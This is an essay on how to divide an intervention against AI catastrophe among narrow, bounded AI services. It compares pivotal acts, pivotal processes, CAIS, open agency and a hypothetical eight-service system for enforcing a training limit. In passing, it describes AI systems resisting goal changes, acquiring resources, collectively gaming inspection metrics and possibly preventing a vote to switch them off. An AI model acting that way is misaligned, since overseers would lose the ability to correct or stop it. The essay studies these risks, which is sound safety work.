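# Splitting a world-stabilizing intervention among many narrow AI services

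## What a stabilizing intervention is, and why one might split it into services

A stabilizing intervention is an action that lastingly prevents anyone from causing a global catastrophe with advanced artificial intelligence (AI). If such an intervention is needed, it is because many people can build AI this dangerous. Suppose that several companies and governments are each close to an AI that could destroy humanity or permanently take control away from it. A careful developer can make its own system safe, but this doesn't make the others' systems safe. Somebody has to change the situation for every developer at once. Some researchers believe that only a very powerful AI could do that, and such an AI could itself cause a catastrophe.

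Some proposals try to avoid this by dividing the work. Instead of one superintelligent agent, many AI systems would each do a narrow job within firm limits, and people would coordinate them. For example, to enforce an international limit on very large training runs (the long computations that produce the most capable AI models), one system might estimate from electricity use where someone is running a large computation. Another might compare chip sales with companies' declared stocks, and a third might draft an inspection schedule for officials to approve or reject. None of these systems would need to be able to run the world, but it is much less obvious whether together they would be any safer than the single agent.

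### The acute risk period and the pivotal act

Much of the vocabulary comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, and its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky. In an appeal to its donors, MIRI (2017) reasoned backwards from a good long-run future to what people would have to do first. It argued that humanity knows little about what the best future looks like, so it needs a stable period in which to find out. Before that, someone must end the *acute risk period*, the time during which some actor could build and release an AI that destroys or permanently disempowers humanity. MIRI put this step first because it expected irreversible decisions about the far future to turn out catastrophically badly if people made them under time pressure. The intervention therefore only has to remove that pressure, so that people with more time can decide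 what the future should be like.

MIRI proposed ending the period with some new technology, which people would most likely obtain soon enough with the help of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds human ability across most intellectual work. It wanted an AGI that carries out assigned tasks rather than acting freely, and that has only the capabilities those tasks require, since every further capability makes the system harder to align, that is, to keep to what its makers intend. MIRI thought a "reasonably small set of concrete science and engineering tasks" might suffice. This partly divides the work, but MIRI gave all the tasks to a single project. The project would need trustworthy command, a lead long enough to spend some of it on safety, and developers who could explain what every part of their system was computing. MIRI knew of no project that met all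 its conditions. It later described itself as regrouping, and it spent part of 2021 and 2022 looking for more promising plans.

A *pivotal act* is a single action, usually by one AI project, that is large enough to end the acute risk period. Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) argues bluntly that someone must perform one. Because chips are everywhere and algorithms keep improving, he expected that two years after the first actor became able to destroy the world, five more would be able to. If the strongest actors all held back, weaker ones would get there somewhat later. If the leader built only a weak and harmless system, the others would still catch up. He concludes that the leader has to use its AI to stop the rest. His usual example is burning all GPUs, the processors on which developers train AI. He does not recommend this, but offers it as a mild overestimate of how much power the real act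 would take.

Yudkowsky also denies that there are any "pivotal weak acts", things an AI could do that are weak enough to be safe for that reason alone yet strong enough to stop everyone else. If such an act existed, he reasons, people could probably do it now. Any plan for splitting the work must address this claim. If he is right, the services must add up to something dangerous even when no single service is, and the split can only change how that dangerous capability is arranged. The claim looks less secure for an intervention that rests on agreement. An international training limit may be out of reach today partly because it is expensive to verify, and fairly ordinary AI systems might help with that. But Yudkowsky also holds that restraint by the powerful only postpones the deadline unless both hardware and software progress halt worldwide, and a limit that still allowed slow progress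 would not count as lasting.

The term "pivotal act" has caused trouble. According to *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific*, a post on the forum LessWrong, it gained ground only from about 2020, and most people seem to have picked it up from context. The original definition, actions that make "a large positive difference a billion years later", came with a warning against stretching it, because researchers are tempted to call whatever they already work on pivotal. A critical reply to the post argues for dropping the term because it draws an artificial line through a continuous range of actions and pushes people towards heroic deeds, which is mostly not how people make complex systems safer. This objection has some merit. If many states kept up a training limit for decades, they might end the acute risk period without any single pivotal act. The term "stabilizing intervention" covers both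 that case and the heroic one.

### Oracles, genies, sovereigns and tools

Discussions of how much freedom the AI doing the work should have usually start from a classification in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). An *oracle* only answers questions; a pocket calculator is a very narrow one. A *genie* carries out a high-level command and then waits for the next. A *sovereign* has an "open-ended mandate" to act in the world towards broad and possibly very long-range objectives. A *tool* is software without goals of its own, like a spreadsheet, although Bostrom warned that a powerful tool may find dangerous solutions in its internal search, or start to behave like an agent without anyone planning it.

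These types differ more in how people use and control them than in what they can do. Katja Grace's reading guide *Superintelligence 15* (2014) places them along two axes, how far the system acts on a set of preferences and how much continuing say people have in what it does. Even an AI that did an office job on its own judgment would count as a sovereign in this sense. Grace also reports Bostrom's view that the line between genie and sovereign is fine and that each type could more or less imitate the others. For example, someone who asks an oracle for the next step, does it, and asks again is using the oracle as a slow genie.

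The distinction matters because a sovereign's mistakes are hard to correct. A sovereign does not wait for approval, so people have no natural point at which to review what it has done and redirect it. If its goals are slightly wrong, it keeps pursuing them and has a reason to prevent anyone from changing them, since a change would get in the way. Its makers therefore need to be right about everything it will ever care about before they switch it on. The sovereign Yudkowsky has in mind would want exactly what humanity would want on fuller reflection, so it could safely ignore any human who tried to stop it. He considers a first attempt at this hopeless because he thinks human values are far too complicated for anyone to teach to a machine in one try.

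A task-limited AI, which completes a specified task and then stops, has less to get right. It has to do the task without wrecking anything else, and it has to actually stop. Afterwards people can inspect the result and decide whether to give it another task. This is an advantage only for errors that people survive and notice, and a single command can do irreversible harm if it is large enough. Previewing the plan also helps less than one would hope. As Grace points out, an AI that misunderstands its user's values, and does not know where, cannot point to the feature of the plan that the user would have hated. Stopping is also difficult to engineer, because almost any goal gives a capable system a reason to keep running until it has reached the goal.

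Choosing a task-limited AI makes the engineering problem easier, but it also makes the political problem harder. Arbital's *AI alignment*, part of an online reference work to which Yudkowsky contributed, lists the autonomous AGI, which neither needs nor accepts further direction, as the hardest kind of friendly AI to build and the one "with the least moral hazard". Nobody can abuse a machine that takes no orders. A task-limited AI continues to take orders, so whoever gives them holds whatever power the machine has.

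### What makes an AI system a service

Splitting the work among services extends the idea of task-limited AI. The fullest account of this approach is K. Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), which describes a service as delivering bounded results with bounded resources in bounded time. In the training-limit example, the result might be a list of sites whose power use suggests an undeclared run. The resources would be a fixed amount of computing and a few named data streams, with no authority to buy more of either. The time might be six hours, after which the process ends whether or not the list is complete.

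This definition doesn't limit how much a service knows or how clever it is. Drexler's favourite example is language translation. A translator does better work if it understands history and human motives, and a translator of chemistry books needs to understand chemistry, so adding knowledge could keep improving the system until it knew more than any person. It would still only turn one text into another. In a talk also called *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2018) described such a system as a mathematical function from character strings to character strings, and thought it was plainly superintelligent and not an agent.

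The bounds matter because of instrumental convergence, the argument that systems with very different final goals have reason to pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources, because these help with nearly any goal. Drexler replies that they help with goals of indefinite scope. For a translator that has to finish a page quickly and cheaply, a plan to acquire more computers is a waste of effort, and developers who optimize the translator for speed and quality will tend to eliminate such plans. This is persuasive for translation but less so for services whose output changes the world a great deal, because limiting the work doesn't limit its consequences, and a service can write a very harmful order in six hours.

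### Comprehensive AI services

Drexler's larger model, comprehensive AI services (CAIS), answers the worry that many narrow systems could never match one general intelligence. He starts from how people build AI, which involves many fairly narrow technical tasks, such as designing a network, tuning its settings and testing the product. AI can take over these tasks piece by piece, and each one it takes over speeds up the rest. Drexler told his audience that by 2018 automated systems were already beating human designers at parts of neural-network design. Progress could become extremely fast in this way, through improvements to the common stock of technology, without any single machine that rewrites itself.

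Generality comes from services that develop new services. When a client wants something that no existing system provides, development services interpret the request, ask about whatever is unclear, build and test a candidate, and then release a stable product. The collection can thus learn to do anything an AGI could do, although no single service can. A finished product, such as a translator, does not contain the development services that built it, and people can test it at length before anyone relies on it. They can also have one service criticise another's proposals. Some products can be agents, such as a self-driving car, which Drexler is willing to call an agent because it plans and acts, but its task is limited to taking someone to an address.

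In 2018 a listener asked Drexler, roughly, whether one general system would simply be better. He answered that nobody could write a coherent training objective that covered organic chemistry, ancient Greek and tennis-playing robots together. That answer now looks weak, since a single language model handles the chemistry and the Greek and can also act as an agent. The services model can still apply, because it describes the job a system does and leaves open what is inside. A general model that gets one assignment, a fixed budget and a deadline still fits the definition. But the limits then have to come from how people deploy the model, because they can no longer rely on it knowing nothing outside its assignment. Yudkowsky had made much the same point, arguing that no one can build a system that can drive red cars but not blue ones.

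Drexler makes no claim that CAIS is safe by nature. He sees no bright line between safe services and unsafe agents, and he concedes that good development services would make a dangerous AGI easier to build, so that someone probably will build one unless others actively prevent it. CAIS by itself, then, does not end the acute risk period and may well sharpen it. His hope is that people would first use the services to prepare defences that hold even against a hostile superintelligence. (He later gave the human role a more definite form in a scheme called open agency, to which Nate Soares of MIRI objected.)

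### Two tests

Suppose a designer has combined services that can enforce the training limit. Two things may have gone wrong, and it is easy to check for only one. The *agency test* is whether the services and the people who run them together behave as one agent, steering steadily towards one set of goals. The *control test* is whether anyone, human or machine, has gained power that those subject to it cannot refuse, reverse, replace or leave.

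A system can pass the agency test and fail the control test. Suppose every service does its job and stops, but only one government's security office may give the orders, and no court can overturn them. The office's factions quarrel and its policy changes from month to month, so the system as a whole pursues no steady goal, yet every data centre in the world has to obey the office. Drexler recognizes this danger. He writes that grabbing resources and influence would only hinder a bounded service, but would come naturally to the organizations that employ such services. In his 2018 talk, he said he worried less about whether organizations could align their AI than about whether the organizations themselves were aligned with general goals.

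In the opposite case, which is a little harder to imagine, a few countries run the services as a trial, any of them can withdraw, and a simple vote switches everything off. The developers have tuned the scheduling service on the number of violations inspectors find. The detection services learn from its schedules, and the report-writing service learns from which reports get approved. After a year, the system as a whole steers towards more findings. It picks easy targets, requests more sensors, and words its reports so that officials sign them. No single service has this goal, and nobody chose it. The system fails the agency test but passes the control test, because the members can still vote to switch it off.

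They can do so only while it remains fairly weak. A much more capable system with the same tendency might prevent the vote, and it would then fail both tests. How worrying this is depends on how readily separate services merge into one agent, and the two sides disagree sharply about that. Yudkowsky thinks that any collection of sufficiently intelligent agents can probably act as one, even when people have set them against each other. Drexler calls the case for treating such a collection as a single agent "extraordinarily weak".

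## Choosing what the intervention must achieve

A designer has to decide what the work is before dividing it among services. "Prevent an AI catastrophe" is too vague an instruction for anyone to carry out. "Let nobody finish a training run above a certain size without inspectors finding out" is much better, since services can help with it and people can check whether the goal has been met. But it may be too modest, because the world could meet it and still suffer the catastrophe.

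Four candidate outcomes illustrate the range. The mildest is to harden software and other defences so that a hostile AI, or a person using one, has few weaknesses to exploit. A verified international limit would stop developers from training the most dangerous systems, with inspections to detect violations. Drexler's "AI-stable world" would protect everyone physically through impartial security services, no matter what hostile AI systems existed. A single actor could also disable all its rivals by force, as in Yudkowsky's example of burning all GPUs.

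The table compares them by reach (how many dangerous actors and kinds of attack they cover), coercion (how much force they use on people who haven't agreed), speed (how soon they would work) and duration (how long they would last).

| Outcome | Reach | Coercion | Speed | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardened software and other defences | Everyone who installs the fixes, but only against the attacks they block | Very little | Starts at once, finishes slowly | Until attackers find new flaws |
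| Verified training limit | Developers in member states, and others whom members can detect and pressure | Inspections at home, pressure on states that refuse | Probably years of negotiation | Until members leave or dangerous training becomes cheap |
| AI-stable world | Physical attacks by anyone | Surveillance everywhere, perhaps limits on what people may own | Has to wait for superintelligent-level services | Indefinite, if the services remain impartial |
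| Unilateral disabling act | Every rival at once | Force against all of them | Fast, once someone has the means | Until rivals rebuild |

The most far-reaching outcomes tend to require the most powerful interventions. Yudkowsky goes further, arguing that anything powerful enough to work is unsafe by default.

### The argument against weak acts

*AGI Ruin* argues that because the other developers don't want to stop and are about as capable as you are, stopping them takes an AI that can work out and do things you can't. But an AI that can overcome several capable opponents can also do enormous harm, so it is safe only if its makers have successfully designed it to be. Yudkowsky compares such a system to a nuclear core, which melts down unless its operators actively maintain the properties that prevent it.

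Another problem is that the AI couldn't practise the real task. Developers usually make a system reliable by letting it fail many times in training, but they couldn't make a thousand failed attempts at burning all GPUs without people noticing. The AI would have to learn in a safer and cheaper setting, and both its skill and its good behaviour would then have to carry over to a situation it had never met. Yudkowsky says he would accept an imperfect system, as long as it did the job with a less than even chance of killing more than a billion people.

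This is a strong argument against the unilateral act. It is weaker against the other outcomes, because how much power an intervention needs depends on how many people resist it. Enforcing a training limit might take little more than inspectors and electricity meters if every government with large data centres wanted the limit, but it would take something like the GPU-burner if none of them did. An intervention that is impossible today could therefore become possible without dangerous AI, because people have changed their minds. To rule this out, Yudkowsky must assume something about politics as well as about AI, namely that enough opponents will remain opposed until it is too late.

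### Critch's pivotal processes

The AI safety researcher Andrew Critch had attacked that premise in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022), several weeks before *AGI Ruin* appeared. He responded to an argument much like Yudkowsky's, which he had heard from dozens of people: if the first group to build a safe AGI allows other projects to continue, one of them will eventually build an unsafe one, so the first group should destroy everyone else's hardware. Critch agrees that allowing other projects to continue would eventually lead to an unsafe AGI, but he would say that "the world" allows them to continue, so the first group doesn't have to stop them alone. A company will probably have other surprising capabilities well before it has AGI. It can demonstrate these to influential outsiders who had thought them impossible, and the outsiders can help bring in regulation.

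Critch also thinks a company does harm merely by intending a unilateral act. Rival companies would learn of the plan, perhaps from departing staff, and fear for their property and even their physical safety. They would then take more risks to build AGI first. The company would need employees willing to sabotage other people's computers, and it would be under pressure to use any powerful technology quickly, before someone could stop it. Critch does want humanity to be able to destroy hardware in an emergency, for example with non-nuclear devices that disable electronics with an electromagnetic pulse (EMP), but he doesn't want AGI developers to plan it.

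*Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (Critch, 2022) quotes the passage on weak acts from *AGI Ruin*, agrees with it, and treats it as a reason why no single actor should attempt the intervention. Critch distinguishes a *pivotal outcome*, a change that puts humanity on a safe path, from a pivotal act, which is one way to bring about such an outcome. His example is an "AI immune system" made up of a far more secure internet and a network of EMP emitters that shut down any equipment that seems to be running a rogue AI. It would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed this system on the world, but what Critch calls a *pivotal process* if several states and companies each designed, built or installed a part of it. He considers the process safer because the world changes piece by piece, and easier because nobody sees a lone group preparing to change everything, though he doesn't predict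 that it will succeed.

Yudkowsky replied in the comments by asking how the dictatorship that would run the emitters would monitor every computer in the world, and what it would do to countries that refused. He had chosen "burn all GPUs" because it was openly frightening, and he suspected that Critch's proposal sounded milder only because it was vaguer. Another reader argued that a system able to recognize rogue AI would have to process a lot of outside data and accept constant updates, so a sufficiently clever AI could probably hack it. A third thought that the emitters would in practice be a kind of missile, and wondered about false alarms and what would happen if the suspect computer was in China or Russia.

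These are good objections to the immune system, and they show that dividing a coercive project among many parties doesn't make it less coercive. A country that refuses the emitters faces the same threat from twenty states as from one laboratory. Dividing the project does change how many people have to agree first and how many can call it off. Critch's argument also assumes that evidence of danger will persuade enough powerful institutions in time, and that the parts they build separately will work together. A commenter on his April post thought persuasion was the biggest crux, and wrote that it is no use announcing that something is the United Nations' job if you have no way to make the United Nations care.

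Critch's division also differs from dividing the work among AI services. One laboratory could use fifty narrow services, each with a budget and a deadline, to disable its rivals, and that would still be a pivotal act. If thirty states jointly operated one powerful general AI, this would count as a pivotal process with almost no decomposition. A designer who wants to avoid both a single agent and a single ruler has to divide the work in both ways.

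### Drexler's AI-stable world

In Section 32 of his 2019 report, Drexler hopes to use AI services defensively to prepare the world so well that it could live alongside superintelligent agents that don't share human values. He starts from the protection people already have, such as police, military intelligence and arms control. Much of this protection is offensive. Deterrence, for example, relies on weapons that can attack, so a state that arms itself for safety frightens its neighbours into arming too. Drexler wants security services that are impartial and truly defensive, and he lists four things that would help create them.

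The work begins with a design contest between AI services at a superintelligent level, in which a red team invents attacks and a blue team invents defences. Much of this could happen in simulation. Drexler would give the simulated attackers favourable physics, so that the exercise doesn't underestimate them, and give the defenders a huge advantage in quantity. The aim is to learn under what conditions the defence wins by a wide margin. Since an unforeseen weapon could defeat the whole plan, the teams would need to explore, at least on paper, nearly the full range of physically possible technologies.

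People would then deploy the winning defences, with ample computing power and equipment, before anyone could carry out the attacks. After this the services would have to watch for threats. Drexler specifies "physically-oriented" surveillance, which has the fairly limited aim of putting an upper bound on what an untrustworthy actor could physically do. In the training-limit example, this might mean checking how many chips a site contains and how much power reaches them, without reading the company's email.

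Finally, the services would use physical security measures to forestall the threats they found. Crude measures might require forceful intervention or tight limits on the physical resources anyone may hold. Drexler expects that better-designed measures could be milder, and that designers could choose whichever effective measures people find most acceptable.

This plan is attractive partly because nobody has to align a superintelligent agent or agree on what humanity ultimately values. Drexler contrasts it with an AGI that takes control of the world and improves it according to human values. He thinks that nobody could define those values in a generally acceptable way, that people wouldn't trust the machine, and that powerful actors would strike first if they saw someone attempting it. His plan avoids this last problem only as long as powerful actors believe the security services are impartial.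 The design contest could make them doubt that, because whoever hosts it ends up with the world's best collection of attacks.

All of this takes time, and Drexler assumes that the preparation is "unopposed" because superintelligent-level services can exist before AGI agents do. People could then put "literally astronomical" resources into defence before a superintelligent enemy appears. He borrows Bostrom's definition, under which an AI has a "superpower" only if its abilities in some area substantially exceed those of the rest of civilization combined. An agent that arrived late in a well-prepared world would have no superpowers, however clever it was. This deals reasonably well with opposition from a future AI, but existing governments can also oppose the preparation or take it over.

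Suppose the United States secretly finds a way to run neural networks far more efficiently. Other countries may well obtain the same AI services through leaks, but only the United States has hardware that can run the strongest ones. Before this breakthrough, each major power might have held back from aggression because the others could defeat and punish it. Now that nobody can punish the United States, it could install the security services by itself, exempt its own forces from them, and keep everyone else under surveillance.

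Drexler doesn't deny that this could happen. He says that automating AI research could open a large gap between the first and second contenders and give the leader decisive advantages, and that fast-improving private tools could concentrate strong capabilities in one place. He insists only that the gap is not inevitable and that people may have some choice about it. The objection therefore doesn't refute his four steps, but it seriously weakens the assumption behind them. A leader that nobody can oppose is free to prepare but has little reason to be impartial. Serious rivals would give the leader good reason to be impartial, but they may be frightened enough to obstruct the work. Even equal powers might not be safe if their AI services advised each of them that whoever attacked first would win.

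Drexler hopes that the interests of "powerful, risk-averse actors" might align well enough for them to cooperate. The hope has some basis, since a government that tried to seize the world and failed could lose everything. But people would have to arrange and verify this cooperation, and he doesn't say how. In section 32.6 he admits that his sketch raises further questions about security policy, physical enforcement, how constitutional orders become entrenched, and how many different systems of law could coexist. A designer can't put these questions off until after the engineering. Services can't protect everyone impartially until someone has decided what counts as a threat, and whoever controls enforcement will be tempted to decide that in their own favour.

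### Finding and fixing software flaws in 2026

Hardening needs no such settlement, and people have now tried it on a large scale. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave companies such as Microsoft, Apple and Google access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find unknown software flaws and write attacks that exploit them. By late May, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic and its partners had identified more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Engadget's *Anthropic says Mythos has already found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities* reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in its Firefox browser, ten times as many as it had found in an older version of the browser with another Claude model. This is rather like the first of Drexler's steps, with an AI devising attacks so that defenders can block them in advance.

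Repair has been much slower. Anthropic's models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws in open-source software by 2 November, according to its public dashboard (Anthropic, 2026). Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of these and confirmed about 94% of those they reviewed. Maintainers had received 5,087 reports, some of them unchecked, and had patched 629 flaws, or about one for every eight reports. Anthropic describes independent human review as the bottleneck.

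Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports that one critic, Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck, counted even fewer fixes, with only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger. Since September, Anthropic had added 4,613 findings to the ledger but marked only 15 as fixed. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool cURL, had received 45 reports and analysed 34, of which 19 weren't vulnerabilities.

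Both totals understate what hardening has achieved, because they cover only open-source software. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that they leave out the flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products. Microsoft's security release for November 2026 addressed 1,235 flaws, up from 63 a year earlier, according to Observer's *Why Major Technology Systems Keep Experiencing Outages, and What Leaders Should Do* (2026). Still, people can clearly now use AI to find flaws much faster than they can repair them.

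The delay matters because information about a flaw is also useful to attackers. In October, developers released fixes for two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language behind a large share of the world's websites. According to The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell*, researchers had spotted some of the underlying weaknesses in 2024 but judged them too complex to exploit, and AI tools then helped turn them into working attacks. The internet company Cloudflare switched on protections about nine hours before the public announcement. It saw tens of thousands of attempted attacks in the 45 minutes after the announcement, and eventually millions. The British government took 32 services offline, largely as a precaution. The PHP Foundation said it had seen no successful attack, but Amazon's security researchers described the flaw as broadly exploited.

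The repair looked a lot like a small pivotal process. MeriTalk's *CISA Urges Immediate Patching of Critical PHP Flaws* describes how PHP's maintainers worked on the fixes for two months before the announcement, while OpenAI, several security companies and government agencies helped with research, testing and coordination. Apparently no organization had to force the others to take part. This is only moderately encouraging for Critch, because everyone involved wanted PHP to be secure, whereas a training limit requires some participants to give up something they want.

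Fixes can also break things. In mid-November a string of failures hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency (NSA), while a fault at the Federal Aviation Administration led to the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. Many people suspected a common cause, but the explanations that the Associated Press collected for the Los Angeles Times' *Tech outages are piling up. Could AI make them the new normal?* (2026) link only the NSA's outage to urgent security patching. Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, said that patching after the PHP alert had kept some systems from coming back up as expected, and that this had happened at the NSA. The agency itself spoke of scheduled routine maintenance and, according to WOKV's *National intelligence director says no signs of cyberattack amid tech outage concerns*, said its mission-critical capabilities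 had remained fully operational.

The other explanations were more ordinary. Microsoft partly blamed a hidden defect in a network fix it had begun installing over the summer. It didn't specify what the fix was for, and said AI hadn't caused the outage. Observer reports that the Transportation Department blamed a router, installed while a contractor was replacing copper lines with fibre, for flooding the air traffic network. JPMorgan Chase cited a software bug, and Apple cited an internal update. The government and the companies said there was no evidence that the failures were connected or that a cyberattack had caused them. *Trump administration officials size-up a bad stretch for tech* (Matishak, 2026) reports that officials testifying to Congress on 18 November pointed more generally to emerging AI capabilities, ageing infrastructure, and increased patching and upgrading.

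It would therefore be wrong to count the whole series as harm from AI-assisted hardening. The NSA case alone shows that such hardening can do harm, and that a defender in a hurry has to weigh the danger of leaving a flaw open against the danger of an untested repair. The more basic weakness of hardening is its limited reach. Even perfect software would not stop a developer from training a dangerous AI or prevent attacks that don't go through computers. Yudkowsky's objection to weak acts applies almost fully here, because patching PHP is safe and useful but doesn't stop any AI project.

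### A training limit as a way to gain time

A verified training limit does act on the projects themselves, but it only delays the danger because, as Yudkowsky argues in *AGI Ruin*, hardware and algorithms keep improving. Suppose a treaty caps training runs at one-tenth of the computation that a dangerous system needs at signing, and better algorithms halve that need every year. After *t* years, a dangerous run takes 1/2^*t* of the original computation. This falls to one-tenth when *t* is log₂ 10, so the treaty would permit a dangerous run after about 3.3 years.

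The members could avoid this by halving the permitted size every year as well. But then inspectors who began with a few enormous data centres would soon have to cover many smaller ones, and eventually perhaps university clusters and office buildings. Because the limit would become more intrusive the longer it lasted, it is a poor permanent solution, but it can be a good temporary one if people use the time well. Maintainers could work through their backlog of flaws, and before anyone builds Drexler's security services, governments could try to settle the constitutional questions he leaves open.

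A limit would also help keep preparation unopposed, since it slows whichever state is ahead and gives its rivals less to fear. The secret hardware advance is a problem here too. Inspectors who estimate computation from electricity use would underestimate how much was happening at a site whose chips do ten times as much work for the same power, so a state with such chips could train a forbidden system without using an unusual amount of electricity. The inspectors would need to examine the chips, or at least find out what the factories were making.

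In the training-limit example, a sensible target is that for a fixed period, say ten years, nobody completes a training run above an agreed size, which falls over time, without the other members finding out in time to stop it. This is specific enough to divide among services, and it doesn't require any of them to defeat a superintelligence. It doesn't answer Yudkowsky's question to Critch about countries that refuse. Members could deny such a country advanced chips, which might be enough if few places can make them. If it isn't, they must either accept a gap in the limit or be prepared to use force, and planning to destroy an unwilling country's data centres would be very close to the unilateral act.

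## Dividing the work among services

A designer could have one very capable AI enforce the training limit. It would monitor the world's data centres, identify those breaking the limit, decide how to respond, and carry out the response. To divide the job, the designer has to decide which of these activities to assign to separate services. It isn't clear how much this helps if some of the activities require great intelligence whichever service does them.

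### The roles in an open agency

In *The Open Agency Model*, Drexler suggests having separate systems propose, criticise, carry out and monitor plans, with goals and plans passed between them in the open. The proposal responds to the usual picture of a dangerous AI, a single agent that keeps its goals and plans inside itself and acts on them. People may be unable to tell what such an agent is planning.

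People first write down a goal and a budget and give them to several generative models, which produce text, images or other output on request. The models write many different plans, other models compare the plans and look for faults, and people choose one. Most of the plans are discarded, which is normal for generative models. Task-focused agents carry out the chosen plan in small steps, and monitoring systems report the results so that people can revise the plan before the next step. The follow-up *Role Architectures* (Drexler, 2023) explicitly leaves the choice to humans and has AI evaluate and explain the options.

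The system that writes a plan doesn't carry it out, so it has to write the plan in a form that other systems can follow. People can often read the plan too, and can reject it if it is poorly explained. This is only a partial safeguard. An official can easily judge a plan to stop chip deliveries to one company until inspectors have visited it, but could miss a great deal in a schedule of ten thousand customs checks.

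Drexler recommends an open agency for work that calls for several skills over a long period, such as building a factory or developing a drug. A single system can handle a task like driving a car or playing a board game, just as a single person can.

Like the definition of a service, these roles don't limit what a system knows or can do. As Drexler writes, "division of labor does not imply division of competence". Similarly, in a court, a brilliant lawyer can prosecute in one trial and defend in the next, but she isn't allowed to decide the verdict in either, even though she knows more than enough law to do so.

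Some readers of the essay were doubtful. One thought that an organization with so many people would be too slow to defeat a hostile AI, and that its parts would push for larger budgets even if each was mostly well-behaved. Another replied that people wouldn't have to approve every step if AI did the evaluating, which would take perhaps ten to twenty times as much computing. That would be faster, but people would then know about the plans mainly through other AIs.

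In his 2019 report, Drexler expects people to let machines make fast tactical decisions, such as launching a defensive missile, and to keep strategic decisions, where quality matters more, for themselves. People can also approve a quick response in advance, as governments do in their nuclear strategies. A limit on AI training leaves more time for decisions than most military problems do, because very large training runs take weeks or months.

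### Goals, awareness, planning and means

Drexler's roles describe who does what. A designer can also consider the components of an agent. To get anything done, an agent needs a goal, an understanding of its situation, the ability to plan, and some means of acting. These are hard to separate within one person, but people working together often divide them. Someone who wants a house supplies the goal, a surveyor studies the ground, an architect plans, and builders carry out the plan.

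AI could separate the components more cleanly, because a planning system can work towards a goal that a user has just typed in and that plays no part in its next job. A chess coach does something similar when she works out the best move for her pupil's opponent. However, it may be difficult to train a powerful general planner without accidentally giving it goals of its own, and a dishonest developer could add them deliberately.

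In the training-limit example, the goal comes from the treaty, and officials should have nearly all the means of acting. The designer should be most careful about any service that combines awareness, planning and means, because it would need only an unintended goal to become a complete agent. A service that can only examine satellite pictures is much less worrying, because all it could do is mislead the inspectors.

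### Eight services for the training limit

The table shows one hypothetical way to split the work, which nobody has tested. The client is whoever gives the service its task and receives the result. The last column marks which services need broad knowledge of the world.

| Service | Input | Output | Time limit | Permitted actions | Client | Broad knowledge? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Chip makers' sales records, owners' declarations, inspectors' counts | Chips that nobody can account for | 1 day | Read the records, flag mismatches | Registry staff | No |
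| Detection of undeclared data centres | Electricity data, satellite images, list of missing chips | Ranked list of suspect sites | 6 hours | Read the named data streams | Duty inspector | Some |
| Workload classification | Power and network readings from declared sites | Probability that a site is training a large model | 1 hour | Read the meters, but not the owners' data | Inspectors for that site | No |
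| Investigation | One suspect site, the inspectors' questions | Rival explanations, with evidence for each | 5 days | Search public records, draft questions for inspectors to ask | Lead inspector | Yes |
| Forecasting | Published research, test results, records of past runs | Size at which a run becomes dangerous, now and in later years | 2 weeks | Read and calculate | Technical committee | Yes |
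| Response planning | A confirmed violation, the treaty's rules, the council's aims | Several plans, with costs and risks | 2 days | Write and simulate plans, contact nobody | Council of member governments | Yes |
| Enforcement support | The plan the council chose | Draft orders, customs notices and inspection schedules | 12 hours | Draft documents for officials to sign | National officials | No |
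| Audit | Logs of the other seven services, old cases | Errors, overruns and unexplained choices | 1 month | Read logs, rerun old cases | Auditors outside the council | Yes |

Suppose a leasing company has bought 40,000 advanced chips, and the registry service can trace only 25,000 of them. The detection service looks for places that could power the other 15,000 and lists a warehouse with a new substation. The investigation service reports that the warehouse might belong to a film studio, a cryptocurrency miner or a hidden AI project, and suggests what an inspector should ask. If the inspector finds a run above the permitted size, the response-planning service offers the council four plans. The council decides to stop further chip sales to the company and cut off the warehouse's power, and the enforcement-support service drafts the orders. Months later, the auditors can check why the detection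 service ranked this warehouse above two others. No service decides that somebody has broken the treaty or takes action against them.

Designers would probably split some of these services further. Drexler sketches an engineering design system in which one part talks with the client, another turns the client's wishes into precise requirements, and a third generates, simulates and scores designs. The response-planning service could have the same structure, with a conversation about what the council wants at one end and a simulator at the other. Drexler doesn't think this makes a system more complicated, because a single large system would have to do the same things internally, where nobody could see them.

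None of the eight services can build a new one. If smugglers start running their chips on diesel generators, electricity data won't reveal them, and the council will have to order a heat-detection service from outside developers. Drexler pictures existing services as tiles that cover a space of possible tasks, with development services to fill the gaps. Filling a gap is slow because the developers have to collect data and train a new service, but the inspectors can then use it like any other.

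Four of the services need broad knowledge, and Drexler expects developers to divide knowledge among services in whatever way works best, without neat boundaries. He still thinks restricting knowledge can add some safety where the task allows it. A registry service with no knowledge of politics can't do much political harm if something goes wrong, but an investigation service would be useless without that knowledge.

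### Soares's dilemma

Nate Soares of MIRI doubts that this kind of division avoids the hard problem. In 2022 he reviewed a series of AI alignment proposals, presenting each through an imaginary version of its author and warning that he was probably misunderstanding some of them. "Imaginary Eric" recommends splitting AI into siloed services, none of which has goals about the future. Soares replies that either the services will fail to capture "the heart of intelligence" and be too weak to matter, or one of them will contain so much general intelligence that its makers face the whole alignment problem for that service.

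He expects that at some point an AI's abilities will suddenly start to carry over to many new kinds of work, while the good behaviour its makers trained into it will not. Putting such a system in a silo doesn't change what it will do when this happens.

The registry, workload-classification and enforcement-support services are on the weak side of this dilemma. They do bookkeeping, metering and paperwork, which may still be much of what inspectors need when governments cooperate. The same is true of the detection service as long as nobody is trying very hard to hide.

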